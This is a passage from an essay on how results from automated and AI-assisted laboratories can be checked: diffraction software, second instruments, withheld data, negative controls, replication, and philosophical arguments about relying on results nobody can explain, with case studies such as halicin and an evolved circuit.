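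Dara does not assume that the predicted structure is the right place to start, but it still depends on one instrument and a list of known crystals. It failed on a family of disordered lithium, manganese and titanium oxides that battery researchers have studied extensively, because the ICSD has no reference structure for them. It also relies on some of the same physics as the generator, since the energies it uses to discard candidates come from the Materials Project, which supplied the A-Lab's targets. The computing takes a median of 89 seconds per pattern, although complicated samples can take hours. The extra measurement needed when several answers remain is a greater burden than the computing.

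Later programs score higher on some tests. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (Yadav, Cheng and Doucet, 2026) reports that its program found the right mineral in 79.7% of 291 patterns, compared with 64.3% for Dara. But GPT-4 helped choose the correct answers and then judged whether each program had matched them, so this benchmark also relies on the same model for both its answers and its scoring, though the team checked the chosen answers by refinement and by eye.

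*MatDiffract* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.3% accuracy on 875 patterns of single minerals, compared with 68.7% for Jade. On 40 laboratory mixtures, the program identified the right combination in 85% of the two-compound mixtures and 70% of the three-compound ones. Its reference library consists of computed crystal structures, which are usually ordered, so a laboratory that used it to check a generator's predictions could identify familiar minerals more accurately and still repeat the A-Lab's mistake about disorder.

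### When the target goes back into the search

How a laboratory uses such software matters as much as the software itself. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used Dara in a search for lithium halide spinels, crystals that conduct lithium ions and might be used in solid-state batteries. The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days, 263 of them proposed by AI agents. Some agents were prompted to investigate anomalies and others to look for patterns, but they all ran on the same model, GPT-5.

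For each sample, the team gave Dara the published structures and added a spinel with the target composition. After the first two batches, the permitted range of one peak-broadening setting was eight times as wide for the spinel as for the other compounds. There may have been good physical reasons for this, but a model whose peaks can broaden more can also account for more of the signal from neighbouring peaks. The laboratory then kept only the best-fitting combination for each sample, so the agents received a measure of how good each fit was but not the list of alternative combinations that Dara was built to provide.

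After the campaign, the team inspected all the patterns by hand. Dara had found the main compounds in every pattern, but it sometimes fitted several spinels to a single peak, usually because the grains in a poorly prepared sample lay in a preferred direction. It also missed some minor impurities whose peaks were weak or hidden under larger ones.

Such errors matter because the team counted a sample as a success only if it was more than 80% spinel, had no large unexplained peak and was conductive enough. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%), so a few misjudged impurities could change the comparison considerably.

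In one of the best-conducting families, 15% to 30% of each sample was another lithium halide already known to conduct well. The agents detected this impurity and tried to remove it, but could not do so without losing the high conductivity. Fei and colleagues conclude that the conductivity probably came from the impurity. They also corrected 13 conductivity values during the campaign after finding problems in the analysis.

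The agents often explained differences in conductivity by how the metal atoms were ordered. The laboratory could not check these explanations because it had only diffraction and electrical measurements. These data lacked the necessary information, so better software for fitting them would not have helped.

### Adding a second instrument

A measurement that works on a different principle can supply information that the original instrument can't. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan et al., 2024) describes a University of Liverpool system that combines mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules, with NMR. The system grades each reaction pass or fail on each measurement, and a reaction normally has to pass both before the robots repeat it or build on it.

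In one set of experiments, the robots tried to make six related molecules called ureas and thioureas. A reaction passed the mass test if the expected product was among the main components, and it passed the NMR test if the spectrum differed from that of the starting materials. Five of the six reactions passed both tests, and all five worked again at a larger scale.

A search for cage-like assemblies of metal ions and organic molecules had no single expected product, so chemists calculated the masses of 110 possible assemblies. Each could carry several different charges, which gave 1,110 values to match. A chance match with one of so many values is quite likely, so the mass test required signals from the same assembly with at least two different charges. The NMR test checked for about as many peaks as the starting materials had, but in new positions, which suggests a symmetrical product. Each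 test produced false positives by itself. Only 2 of 18 combinations passed both tests, and both produced assemblies that chemists already knew. Robots repeated each of the two six times and then tested whether the assemblies could hold any of six small molecules. One held three of them, and the other held none.

The second instrument protects against an error only if the rule uses what that instrument can detect. When the robots later attached new groups to the ureas and thioureas, the NMR spectra were too crowded for the software to use, so it checked these products by mass alone. One product had folded into an unexpected ring but passed because it had the same mass as the target. A person noticed the problem in the recorded NMR spectrum, and X-ray analysis of a crystal confirmed it. The earlier NMR rule probably would not have caught the error, because a ring-shaped product also changes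 the spectrum.

Requiring a combination to pass both tests can also exclude interesting results. One combination in the cage search passed the NMR test but failed the mass test. Chemists have not been able to determine what it made, but they know about it because the system stores failures. Dai and colleagues accept that rules written by experts introduce confirmation bias, so the decision rule is less independent of its designers' expectations than the two instruments are of each other. The system also took more than a year to develop and debug before it was stable enough for these experiments.

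### Holding back part of the data

Protein crystallographers have a cheaper defence against fitting a model to noise. They measure the amplitudes, *F*, of thousands of reflections from a crystal, and adjust a model of the protein until it predicts them well. The usual measure of misfit is:

R = sum of |*F* measured − *F* calculated| / sum of *F* measured

Adjusting the model tends to lower R even when the changes only fit noise. In 1992 Axel Brünger introduced the *free R value* to expose this. As *To B or not to B* explains, crystallographers leave some reflections out of the refinement and calculate R separately for them. A change should improve the predictions for these withheld reflections if it captures something real about the protein, but not if it only fits noise.

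The gap between the two values is therefore a sign of overfitting. *Deformable complex network for refining low-resolution X-ray structures* reports an average gap of 5.8 percentage points over 16 structures for its new refinement method, and larger average gaps for older methods. Krause, Niepötter and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies*, extend the approach beyond proteins, using withheld data to decide whether extra adjustable quantities improve a model of how electrons are distributed in a crystal.

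The withheld reflections come from the same crystal and instrument as the rest, so a contaminated crystal or a badly calibrated instrument affects both sets. Withholding data also cannot distinguish two structures that predict nearly the same pattern, such as the ordered and random versions of the A-Lab's lead, antimony and tin oxide. *Structural biology data archiving* therefore recommends asking whether a model explains knowledge not used to build it, and whether its testable predictions are correct.

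The withheld data also have to stay unused. *PDB_REDO* describes software that re-refines published protein structures and checks whether each free set is unbiased. For example, if the free R is lower than the ordinary R, the software treats the set as biased. A machine could bias a free set without refining against it, by trying hundreds of models and keeping the one with the lowest free R. It would then be selecting partly for favorable random errors, as a screen does when it picks the highest yield.

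Withholding data for a test leaves less for the fit. *A trimethoprim derivative impedes antibiotic resistance evolution* reports that setting aside 5% of the reflections gave free sets of 763 and 512 reflections, too few for a stable value. The researchers worried that withholding more would blur their picture of the protein, so they divided the reflections into 20 subsets and performed a complete cross-validation, in which each subset serves once as the free set.

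Some crystallographers doubt that it is still necessary to set aside data for cross-validation. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* argues that refinement software now keeps bond lengths and angles close to known values, which prevents the severe distortions that overfitting used to cause. That argument is weaker for a new inorganic crystal, where there may be much less prior knowledge to constrain the model.

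An automated laboratory can also withhold whole experiments. The chemists tested TEMPO on boronic acids that the robots had never handled, so the data used to check the rule had played no part in forming it. This tests a claim about how widely the rule applies, which withholding points from a single measurement cannot do.

### Running experiments that should produce nothing

In a *negative control*, researchers remove the supposed cause and check whether the signal disappears. This can reveal that a real signal comes from a different source, which withheld data cannot do. Such controls matter in research on making ammonia from nitrogen gas with electricity, where experiments often produce less than one part per million of ammonia. *Development of a Near-Infrared Photoacoustic System* notes that this much could easily come from the air, human breath or the gas supply.

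One group spent years trying to reproduce published results in water-based solutions. The group reports in *Electrochemical ammonia synthesis* that it reduced background contamination in its equipment to 10 parts per billion. When the researchers were less careful, chemicals, nitrile gloves and the gas stream could contribute up to 300 parts per billion, which they at first mistook for success.

The group and its collaborators then published a set of controls (Andersen and colleagues, 2019, *A rigorous electrochemical ammonia synthesis protocol with quantitative isotope measurements*). The most important is to run the experiment with nitrogen-15 gas, a rare, heavier form of nitrogen. Ammonia made from this gas contains nitrogen-15, whereas ammonia from gloves or breath contains nitrogen-14, which makes up nearly all natural nitrogen. NMR can distinguish the two because the ammonium signal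 splits into three lines with nitrogen-14 and two with nitrogen-15.

Nitrogen-15 in the ammonia does not prove that the experiment made it, because the labelled gas can contain impurities too. Andersen and colleagues therefore require the experiment to produce the same amount of ammonia with labelled gas as with ordinary nitrogen. They found that the most promising pure-metal catalysts made no ammonia in water, but that an older method, which deposits lithium metal in an organic solvent, did make it.

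The lithium result also helped to validate the controls. The group already had many experiments that failed the controls, but researchers can't learn which claims are true from a test that rejects everything. The group searched the literature for a method that might pass, and chose lithium because its reported yield of more than one part per million was well above the usual contamination.

Labelled gas is expensive, so the protocol recirculates it. *Magnesium-Mediated Electrochemical Synthesis of Ammonia* describes three cheaper controls: running the equipment without a voltage, replacing the nitrogen with argon, and leaving a sample open to the air. None produced detectable ammonia. The solvent used in *Molecular Electrocatalysis Coupled With a Palladium Membrane Reactor Affords Selective Nitrogen Reduction* contains nitrogen, so it could have been a source of the ammonia. The researchers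 replaced it with acetic acid, which contains no nitrogen, and still obtained ammonia.

A control can be contaminated, as Leadbeater's supposedly metal-free coupling was with palladium. Controls of this kind can rule out particular unintended sources of the signal, but the test still depends on the assumption that no other unintended source produced it.

### Sending the work to another laboratory

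Repeating a test in another laboratory changes many conditions at once, including some that nobody has thought to control. The other laboratory has its own water, gloves, air, instruments and habits. Repeats on the same equipment change few of these conditions, so they mainly measure random error.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose each laboratory has its own constant bias, and each run adds a separate random error. The variance of the overall average is then:

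variance = (variance of laboratory biases / number of laboratories) + (variance of run errors / total number of runs)

If laboratory bias and the random error in each run both have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points of yield, the average of 100 runs in one laboratory has a standard error of about 5.0 points. The average of one run in each of four laboratories has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Four runs can therefore give a more precise average than 100, provided the laboratories' biases are independent.

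Tests in two laboratories may not be independent, because both laboratories can buy the same contaminated reagent, use the same robot or compare their products with the same faulty database entry. In the ammonia work, groups at Stanford had already had some success with the lithium method, and the teams then confirmed it together in separate laboratories. That reduced the risk of contamination peculiar to one building. But the teams shared a procedure and worked on the same paper, so the confirmation was less independent in protocol and institution.

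Replication is slow, and a failed one is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues point out that a contradictory result may come from a false theory, but also from measurement error, a departure from the protocol or a hidden influence. The ammonia group's failures became more informative once the group knew its background level and had a method that worked.

Secrecy can also hinder independent testing, though less than it might seem. The team's yield calculation is confidential, so outsiders who repeated the TEMPO reactions would have to measure the yields in their own way. For the narrow question of whether TEMPO helps, that would be a more independent test than rerunning the company's software.

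### Whether a good control requires an explanation

A sceptic might object that all these remedies depend on understanding, because someone had to know that gloves release ammonia or that two molecules can have the same mass. If nobody understands a machine's result, perhaps nobody can design a good control for it.

The objection conflates knowing how an instrument can give a false reading with knowing why the result occurs. The nitrogen-15 control requires a good deal of the first kind of knowledge but almost none of the second. A chemist can use it to establish that ammonia came from the gas without knowing how lithium helps to break the bond between nitrogen atoms.

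Knowledge of instruments is also easier to reuse. Once chemists know how contamination enters an ammonia experiment, they can run the same controls on a thousand proposed catalysts, even though each catalyst may need its own explanation. They can also measure some error rates without explaining the result, by testing the instrument on samples whose contents they know, as Dara's developers did with their powder mixtures.

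The objection is partly right, because a targeted control, like the detergent test for drug candidates, can detect only an artefact that someone has already thought of. When a machine proposes an unfamiliar kind of material or uses a new measurement, few artefacts may be known. Broader checks, such as leaving out one ingredient at a time or asking another laboratory to repeat the work, can expose an error that no one anticipated.

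Sometimes testing a claim requires some of the knowledge needed to explain it. In the lithium halide campaign, an impurity may have been carrying the ions, so accurate conductivity readings could still be misleading about the spinel. To design a control for that, researchers needed to know which other compounds conduct lithium well, which is already part of an explanation of why the sample conducts.

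## The case for relying on results that no one can explain

A laboratory can often design good controls for a result without knowing why the result occurs. Defenders of unexplained results go a step further and argue that people can also use such a result. Their argument has three premises:

1. A claim earns belief from how people tested it, not from how it arose.
2. People can test a claim severely without having an explanation for it.
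3. Someone who uses a result only under the conditions of the test relies on the outcome claim and nothing more.

If all three are true, this kind of use doesn't require an explanation. A chemist could add TEMPO to a coupling between two compounds from the original plates while copper chemists still disagreed about the mechanism.

### Where an idea comes from

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the *context of discovery*, in which scientists arrive at a claim, from the *context of justification*, in which they give reasons to believe it. August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it.

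*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. Scientists keep making discoveries with models nobody can interpret, though philosophers often doubt that good science can come from them. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a model's output as the finding itself. If the output only suggests where to look, and people then justify the resulting claim by other means, the justification doesn't depend on the network's inner logic.

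One of his examples comes from mathematics. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties, and its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They worked out which three geometric quantities mattered most, guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved the corrected version. Readers of the proof don't need to know that a network was involved.

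Physical science has no such proofs, so Duede's second example is closer to an automated laboratory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best theory of where aftershocks follow an earthquake scored 0.583, and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three quantities the theory had neglected accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede argues that a theory using these quantities should be believed only if it fits with physics and its own predictions succeed. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported in 2019 that a model with two adjustable parameters scored as well as the network. Their result makes the network look unnecessary but doesn't count against the three quantities, as one would expect on Duede's view.

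The TEMPO project fits this pattern well, since GPT-5.4's proposal was part of discovery and the 10,080 reactions were part of justification. The A-Lab fits it less well, because one of its neural networks identified the compounds in each sample, and those identifications were part of the evidence. Duede says that a model's past accuracy usually doesn't meet the standard of justification in most disciplines. His defence therefore covers using an opaque model to generate a claim, but not using one to test it.

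A critic of the first premise can reply that a claim's origin affects how much a test is worth. The generator's record helps set the prior odds, its training data may be the source of a shared assumption, and a pass means less if the machine made 19 failed attempts first. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds a worry about accountability. Scientists accept ideas from colleagues whose thinking they can't inspect, partly because they can question those colleagues, who have reputations to lose. An AI agent has no reputation, and its answers may not reflect how it reached the result. Mo cites an evaluation of two automated research systems that found errors, such as cherry-picked benchmarks and test data leaking into training, that readers of the finished papers could easily miss. Finding them required the logs and code.

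But Mo proposes automatic records of which data supported which conclusion and which experiment tested which hypothesis, not models that people can interpret. These records help a reader judge the test, but they don't explain why the claim is true. The first premise still holds if it allows people to use a claim's history as evidence of how well it was tested.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

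The second premise needs an account of how someone can be justified in believing a result without following the steps that led to it. Durán and Formanek (2018) offer one for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, starting from a problem posed by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result, and *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. Large simulations have too many steps for anyone to check, so if justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a large simulation's result.

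Durán and Formanek respond with a version of *reliabilism*, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, whose next cup is likely to be good too. Their version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

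Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know why a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, because they think a researcher who trusts a checking method should be able to give reasons for trusting it. They describe four sources of reliability. The first is verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, together with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness, or agreement between models built in different ways. For example, one simulation of an epidemic in Italy followed individual people and another followed regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. The third is the techniques' record of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

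They don't measure how much each source contributes. They also admit that they can't say where the chain of reliable methods ends, since each check depends on other methods that need checking. This seems tolerable, because checking a thermometer also depends on other methods that need checking.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what a process is reliable *at*. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label faces as criminal or non-criminal. The network scored 0.954 on the same scale as the aftershock forecasts. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had been detecting something real in the photographs. Durán argues that the researchers still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal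 because of their face. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West have suggested that the network may have learned to detect smiles. The network was good at reproducing the labels in this collection, which its designers mistook for an ability to identify criminals.

Any process belongs to many kinds, and its success rate differs from one kind to another. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Software that correctly identifies ordered crystals 90% of the time may do much worse with disordered ones, and a new generator may propose mostly disordered crystals. A laboratory therefore needs evidence of reliability on claims like the one it is assessing.

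*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) considers how to obtain such evidence when direct checks are impossible. Radio telescopes around the world sample the light from a black hole so sparsely that many images fit the same data, and software has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Machine learning could help to clear a backlog of data, but it might add more assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. They are more worried about opacity in simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Machine-learning methods that rely on those simulations could inherit their errors. This is another case of a shared assumption, though a physical laboratory can at least check its instruments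 on known samples.

### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long relied on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Structural engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand, London says, but medicine's knowledge of underlying causes is "in its infancy". Careful trials are therefore often more trustworthy than the theories offered to explain their results. London concludes that a general preference for explainable tools over more accurate ones would harm patients. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, treats London's argument as the best objection to its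 own position.

Unexplained drugs are probably rarer than the popular version of this argument suggests. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) cites estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. The researchers then used software to predict targets for the drugs that seemed to have none, and searched the literature for confirmation. Most of the targets were already in published papers that the databases had missed, which left only 13 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with unknown targets. Even when a drug's target is known, however, researchers may not know how acting on it helps the patient.

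US law allows a drug to be approved without an explanation of how it works. Since 1962 companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA has generally taken this to mean at least two trials, though since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in each trial, and the errors are independent, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. This calculation does not depend on how the drug works. Drug labels must summarise the mechanism if it is established or state that it is unknown. Knowledge of the mechanism can still help, and draft FDA guidance from 2023 lists it among the kinds of evidence that can support a single trial.

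The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows the danger of trusting an explanation before testing the outcome. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so many cardiologists reasoned that the drugs would save lives. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo and randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed.

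Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the explanation predicted, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo. London gives similar examples from cancer care. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise.

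This is good evidence for testing outcomes, but it doesn't show that explanations are worthless. The cardiologists had a plausible claim about mechanism that nobody had tested, and the trial refuted it. The case also shows a risk of relying on outcomes. The claim that the drug suppressed extra heartbeats was true and well confirmed, but patients cared about a different outcome. An automated laboratory that judges reactions by estimated yield, or materials by a single stiffness reading, can also substitute what it measures for the outcome that matters.

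Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think that arguments like London's set up a false choice, because doctors can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs fail them, so an explanation that shows early on that a model is implausible can prevent a wasted trial. They also reject the analogy with drugs, pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because users need some knowledge of how a complex device can fail. They add that even if medicine has often had to do without explanations, it should still look for them.

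Defenders of the argument from testing can accept most of this. They can agree that an explanation is valuable, but they say that a result can be used without one within tested conditions. The radiography example also concerns how an instrument can fail rather than why a result occurs.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* relays the objection that, while researchers often claim that drug trial results carry over to ordinary practice, a machine-learning model can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city because the patients or the data differ. That seems right for a model that makes a new decision about every patient. It applies less to a molecule or material that a machine has proposed, because people can test the molecule or material itself, which stays the same even if the machine changes or disappears.

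### Halicin

A machine picked out the antibiotic candidate halicin, and people then tested it. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues measured whether each of 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. About 5% did. The team trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank 6,111 compounds from a library of drugs and drug candidates.

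The researchers tested 99 of the highest-ranked compounds, and 51 inhibited growth. Only 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked compounds did. They chose one of the 51, partly because its structure was unlike those of known antibiotics, and named it halicin. It had previously been studied as a possible diabetes treatment. The network had learned to associate chemical structures with inhibited growth, but its predictions did not include an explanation of how halicin would kill bacteria.

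The first test was not very independent of the network, since it used the same species and kind of growth measurement as the training data. The later tests had less in common with that data. In them, halicin killed other dangerous species and cleared infections in mice, including one caused by a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted the available antibiotics. A compound that only disturbed the growth measurement would not have had these effects.

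The team also reported its search for a mechanism in the same paper. Biologists often find an antibiotic's target by breeding resistant bacteria and seeing which genes have changed, but *E. coli* developed no resistance to halicin in 30 days. So the researchers examined which genes the bacteria switched on and off, and used a dye that responds to the voltage across the cell membrane. They concluded that halicin probably disrupts the difference in acidity across the membrane, which is part of the gradient bacteria use to make energy.

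Halicin supports the first two premises. Before the team had a mechanism, it had good evidence that the compound killed bacteria, and the mice would still have recovered even if the proposed mechanism turned out to be wrong. But none of this evidence came from patients, so a doctor who prescribed halicin would be going beyond the tested conditions, with or without an explanation.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

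There are two philosophical objections to the idea that testing alone can be enough. The first concerns a model's link to the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he built with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. People can learn from this model without knowing how a computer runs it, or even whether a computer is involved. But the model showed only how segregation *could* arise until researchers collected evidence about real people's preferences. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, and argues that this, rather than a model's opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through the model.

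This helps the defenders by making opacity less important, but it also shows that they can't rely on a model's success alone. Before anyone tested halicin, its high score was only a fact about the network. The experiments then confirmed the prediction in real bacteria, but they did not provide evidence that the chemical features the network used are what make halicin work.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the gap. Scientists train these models on real data, so the models are already better grounded than Schelling's checkerboard. The gap, in Jensen's view, is that users don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns the models find, which Jensen calls *mechanism uncertainty*. Jensen compares the models to phenomenological models, which describe how things behave without fully explaining the causes. The tables of TEMPO yields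 are similar. On either view, the gap prevents people from understanding why TEMPO works but gives them no reason to doubt the measured increase.

The other, more direct objection comes from Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim normally takes evidence of both *difference-making* and a mechanism connecting cause and effect. Difference-making means that the effect is more or less common when the cause is present. Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own, because a third factor may produce both the supposed cause and the effect, and another process may cancel or outweigh the mechanism, as happened with the heart drugs.

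If they are right, the argument from testing has a problem, because "TEMPO raises the yield" is itself a causal claim. A strict outcome claim would be only that yields were higher in the wells with TEMPO, but anyone who adds TEMPO to a new reaction assumes that it will cause a higher yield.

The best reply depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. Phyllis Illari pointed out in 2011 that Russo and Williamson's thesis could require either evidence *that* some mechanism exists or knowledge of the mechanism's details. A controlled experiment can provide the first. If two sets of reactions differ only in whether they contain TEMPO, and the yield rises with the dose, something about TEMPO is very probably producing the difference. The experiment has ruled out most of the third factors that evidence of a mechanism was supposed to rule out. If the thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism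 exists, it is compatible with relying on unexplained results.

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many physicians rejected his conclusions, partly because they didn't fit any accepted theory of disease. Supporters of the thesis cite the case to show that doctors look for mechanisms before they accept a cause. But it also shows that patients can die while doctors wait for a mechanism, which counts against the stronger reading of the thesis.

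Evidence of mechanism matters most when a good controlled experiment is impossible. In 2025 doctors treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. No company could run a large trial of a drug made for one child. That November Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior FDA officials, outlined a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases. Developers would identify the biological abnormality behind the disease, aim the treatment at it, and know how the disease progresses without treatment. They would also confirm that the treatment had reached or edited its target, and show that patients improved.

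The pathway gives mechanism more weight than the usual two-trial standard does, but it still requires evidence that patients improve, and an agency policy can't remove the statutory requirement for substantial evidence. The pathway therefore doesn't make explanation a general requirement for use. Prasad and Makary would let a well-understood mechanism make up for a shortage of patients, but a laboratory that can repeat a reaction thousands of times doesn't have a comparable shortage of data.

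### Staying within the tested conditions

The third premise is the hardest to apply, though it looks almost like a definition, because no two uses of a result are identical. A chemist who repeats a TEMPO coupling uses a different flask and bottle of solvent, in different weather. Without an explanation, no one can be sure which differences matter. Leadbeater's group would have said that another chemist with a fresh bottle of sodium carbonate was working under the same conditions, but the reaction depended on traces of palladium in the sodium carbonate.

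A defender can reply that testers can deliberately vary the conditions, using several suppliers, operators and batches, and then claim only that the result holds across that range. London similarly recommends that developers of medical AI state the tasks for which they have validated a system, look for the conditions under which it fails, and keep checking its accuracy after hospitals begin to use it.

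Statistics gives a rough idea of how much such testing can establish. If a result holds in all of *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about:

maximum failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 successes in a row. The limit also applies only if future uses resemble the trials on average. Three hundred successes with one supplier's reagent are closer to one trial than to 300 as evidence about whether another supplier's reagent will work.

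The premise is therefore sound for uses that people have sampled well, but becomes less secure as conditions drift or rarer failures start to matter. People can sometimes notice drift without an explanation. A chemist who uses TEMPO on an electron-poor boronic acid will measure the yield anyway, and a failure wastes a little material and an afternoon. The harm from the heart drugs was much harder to see. Patients with damaged hearts often die, and a doctor who lost a few more of them had no obvious reason to blame the treatment. The difference became clear only in comparison with a placebo group, so justifying the use of an unexplained drug takes far more testing than justifying the use of an unexplained additive.

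## What an explanation adds to a confirmed result

A chemist can use TEMPO within the tested conditions without knowing why it works, but an explanation could still help chemists predict where a result will stop holding, identify possible harms that nobody measured, narrow the search for the fault when something fails, and rule out rival hypotheses. More testing can sometimes provide the same benefits, though the effort required varies widely.

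In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that scientists use theories they understand to find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and know when a theory breaks down. He compares a theory nobody understands to a chess engine's move, which grandmasters trust because the engine wins. His essay offers no measurements, so the argument needs supporting examples.

### Predicting where a result will stop holding

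In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

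Engineers would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip, only 100 cells in one corner of it. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits specified each candidate circuit. The program began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with high scores. The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly with the tone. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

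Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. He held as many cells as he could at constant values without affecting performance, which left 32. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them constant. It did much worse when he held one of them constant, although that cell's logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields, which the wiring diagram would not show.

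The circuit passed every test used during its evolution, but it worked perfectly only under narrow conditions. During the run, the chip's case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the two tones flickered. The circuit also depended on its particular piece of silicon. Its score fell by about 7% when Thompson loaded it onto a different area of the same chip, and it did worse on another chip of the same model.

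An engineer with even a rough explanation of the circuit could predict both limits. Without a clock, the circuit can keep time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature and differs slightly from chip to chip. The scores did not reveal either limit because they all came from one area of one chip at nearly the same temperature.

Thompson later found that the circuit responded to the length of a single pulse, 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. All activity in the circuit stopped within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse and did not resume until the pulse ended. Yet within another 200 nanoseconds, the output was correct for that pulse's length. Thompson could not find what had stored this information. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour, and his best guess was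 a slow change in electric charge somewhere in the silicon. He had more success explaining the apparently unconnected cells. They lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and disturbing them probably changed the delays.

This incomplete explanation was still useful. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change behaviour, which a half-second test is very unlikely to reveal. Every pulse returned Thompson's circuit to the same inactive state, so such a fault was very unlikely. Establishing that by testing alone would have required watching the circuit for about as long as it was meant to be used.

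Testing under more conditions is a good substitute for an explanation when the concern is temperature or differences between chips. Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) presented a strategy for evolving robust circuits, and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) described an experiment with four chips.

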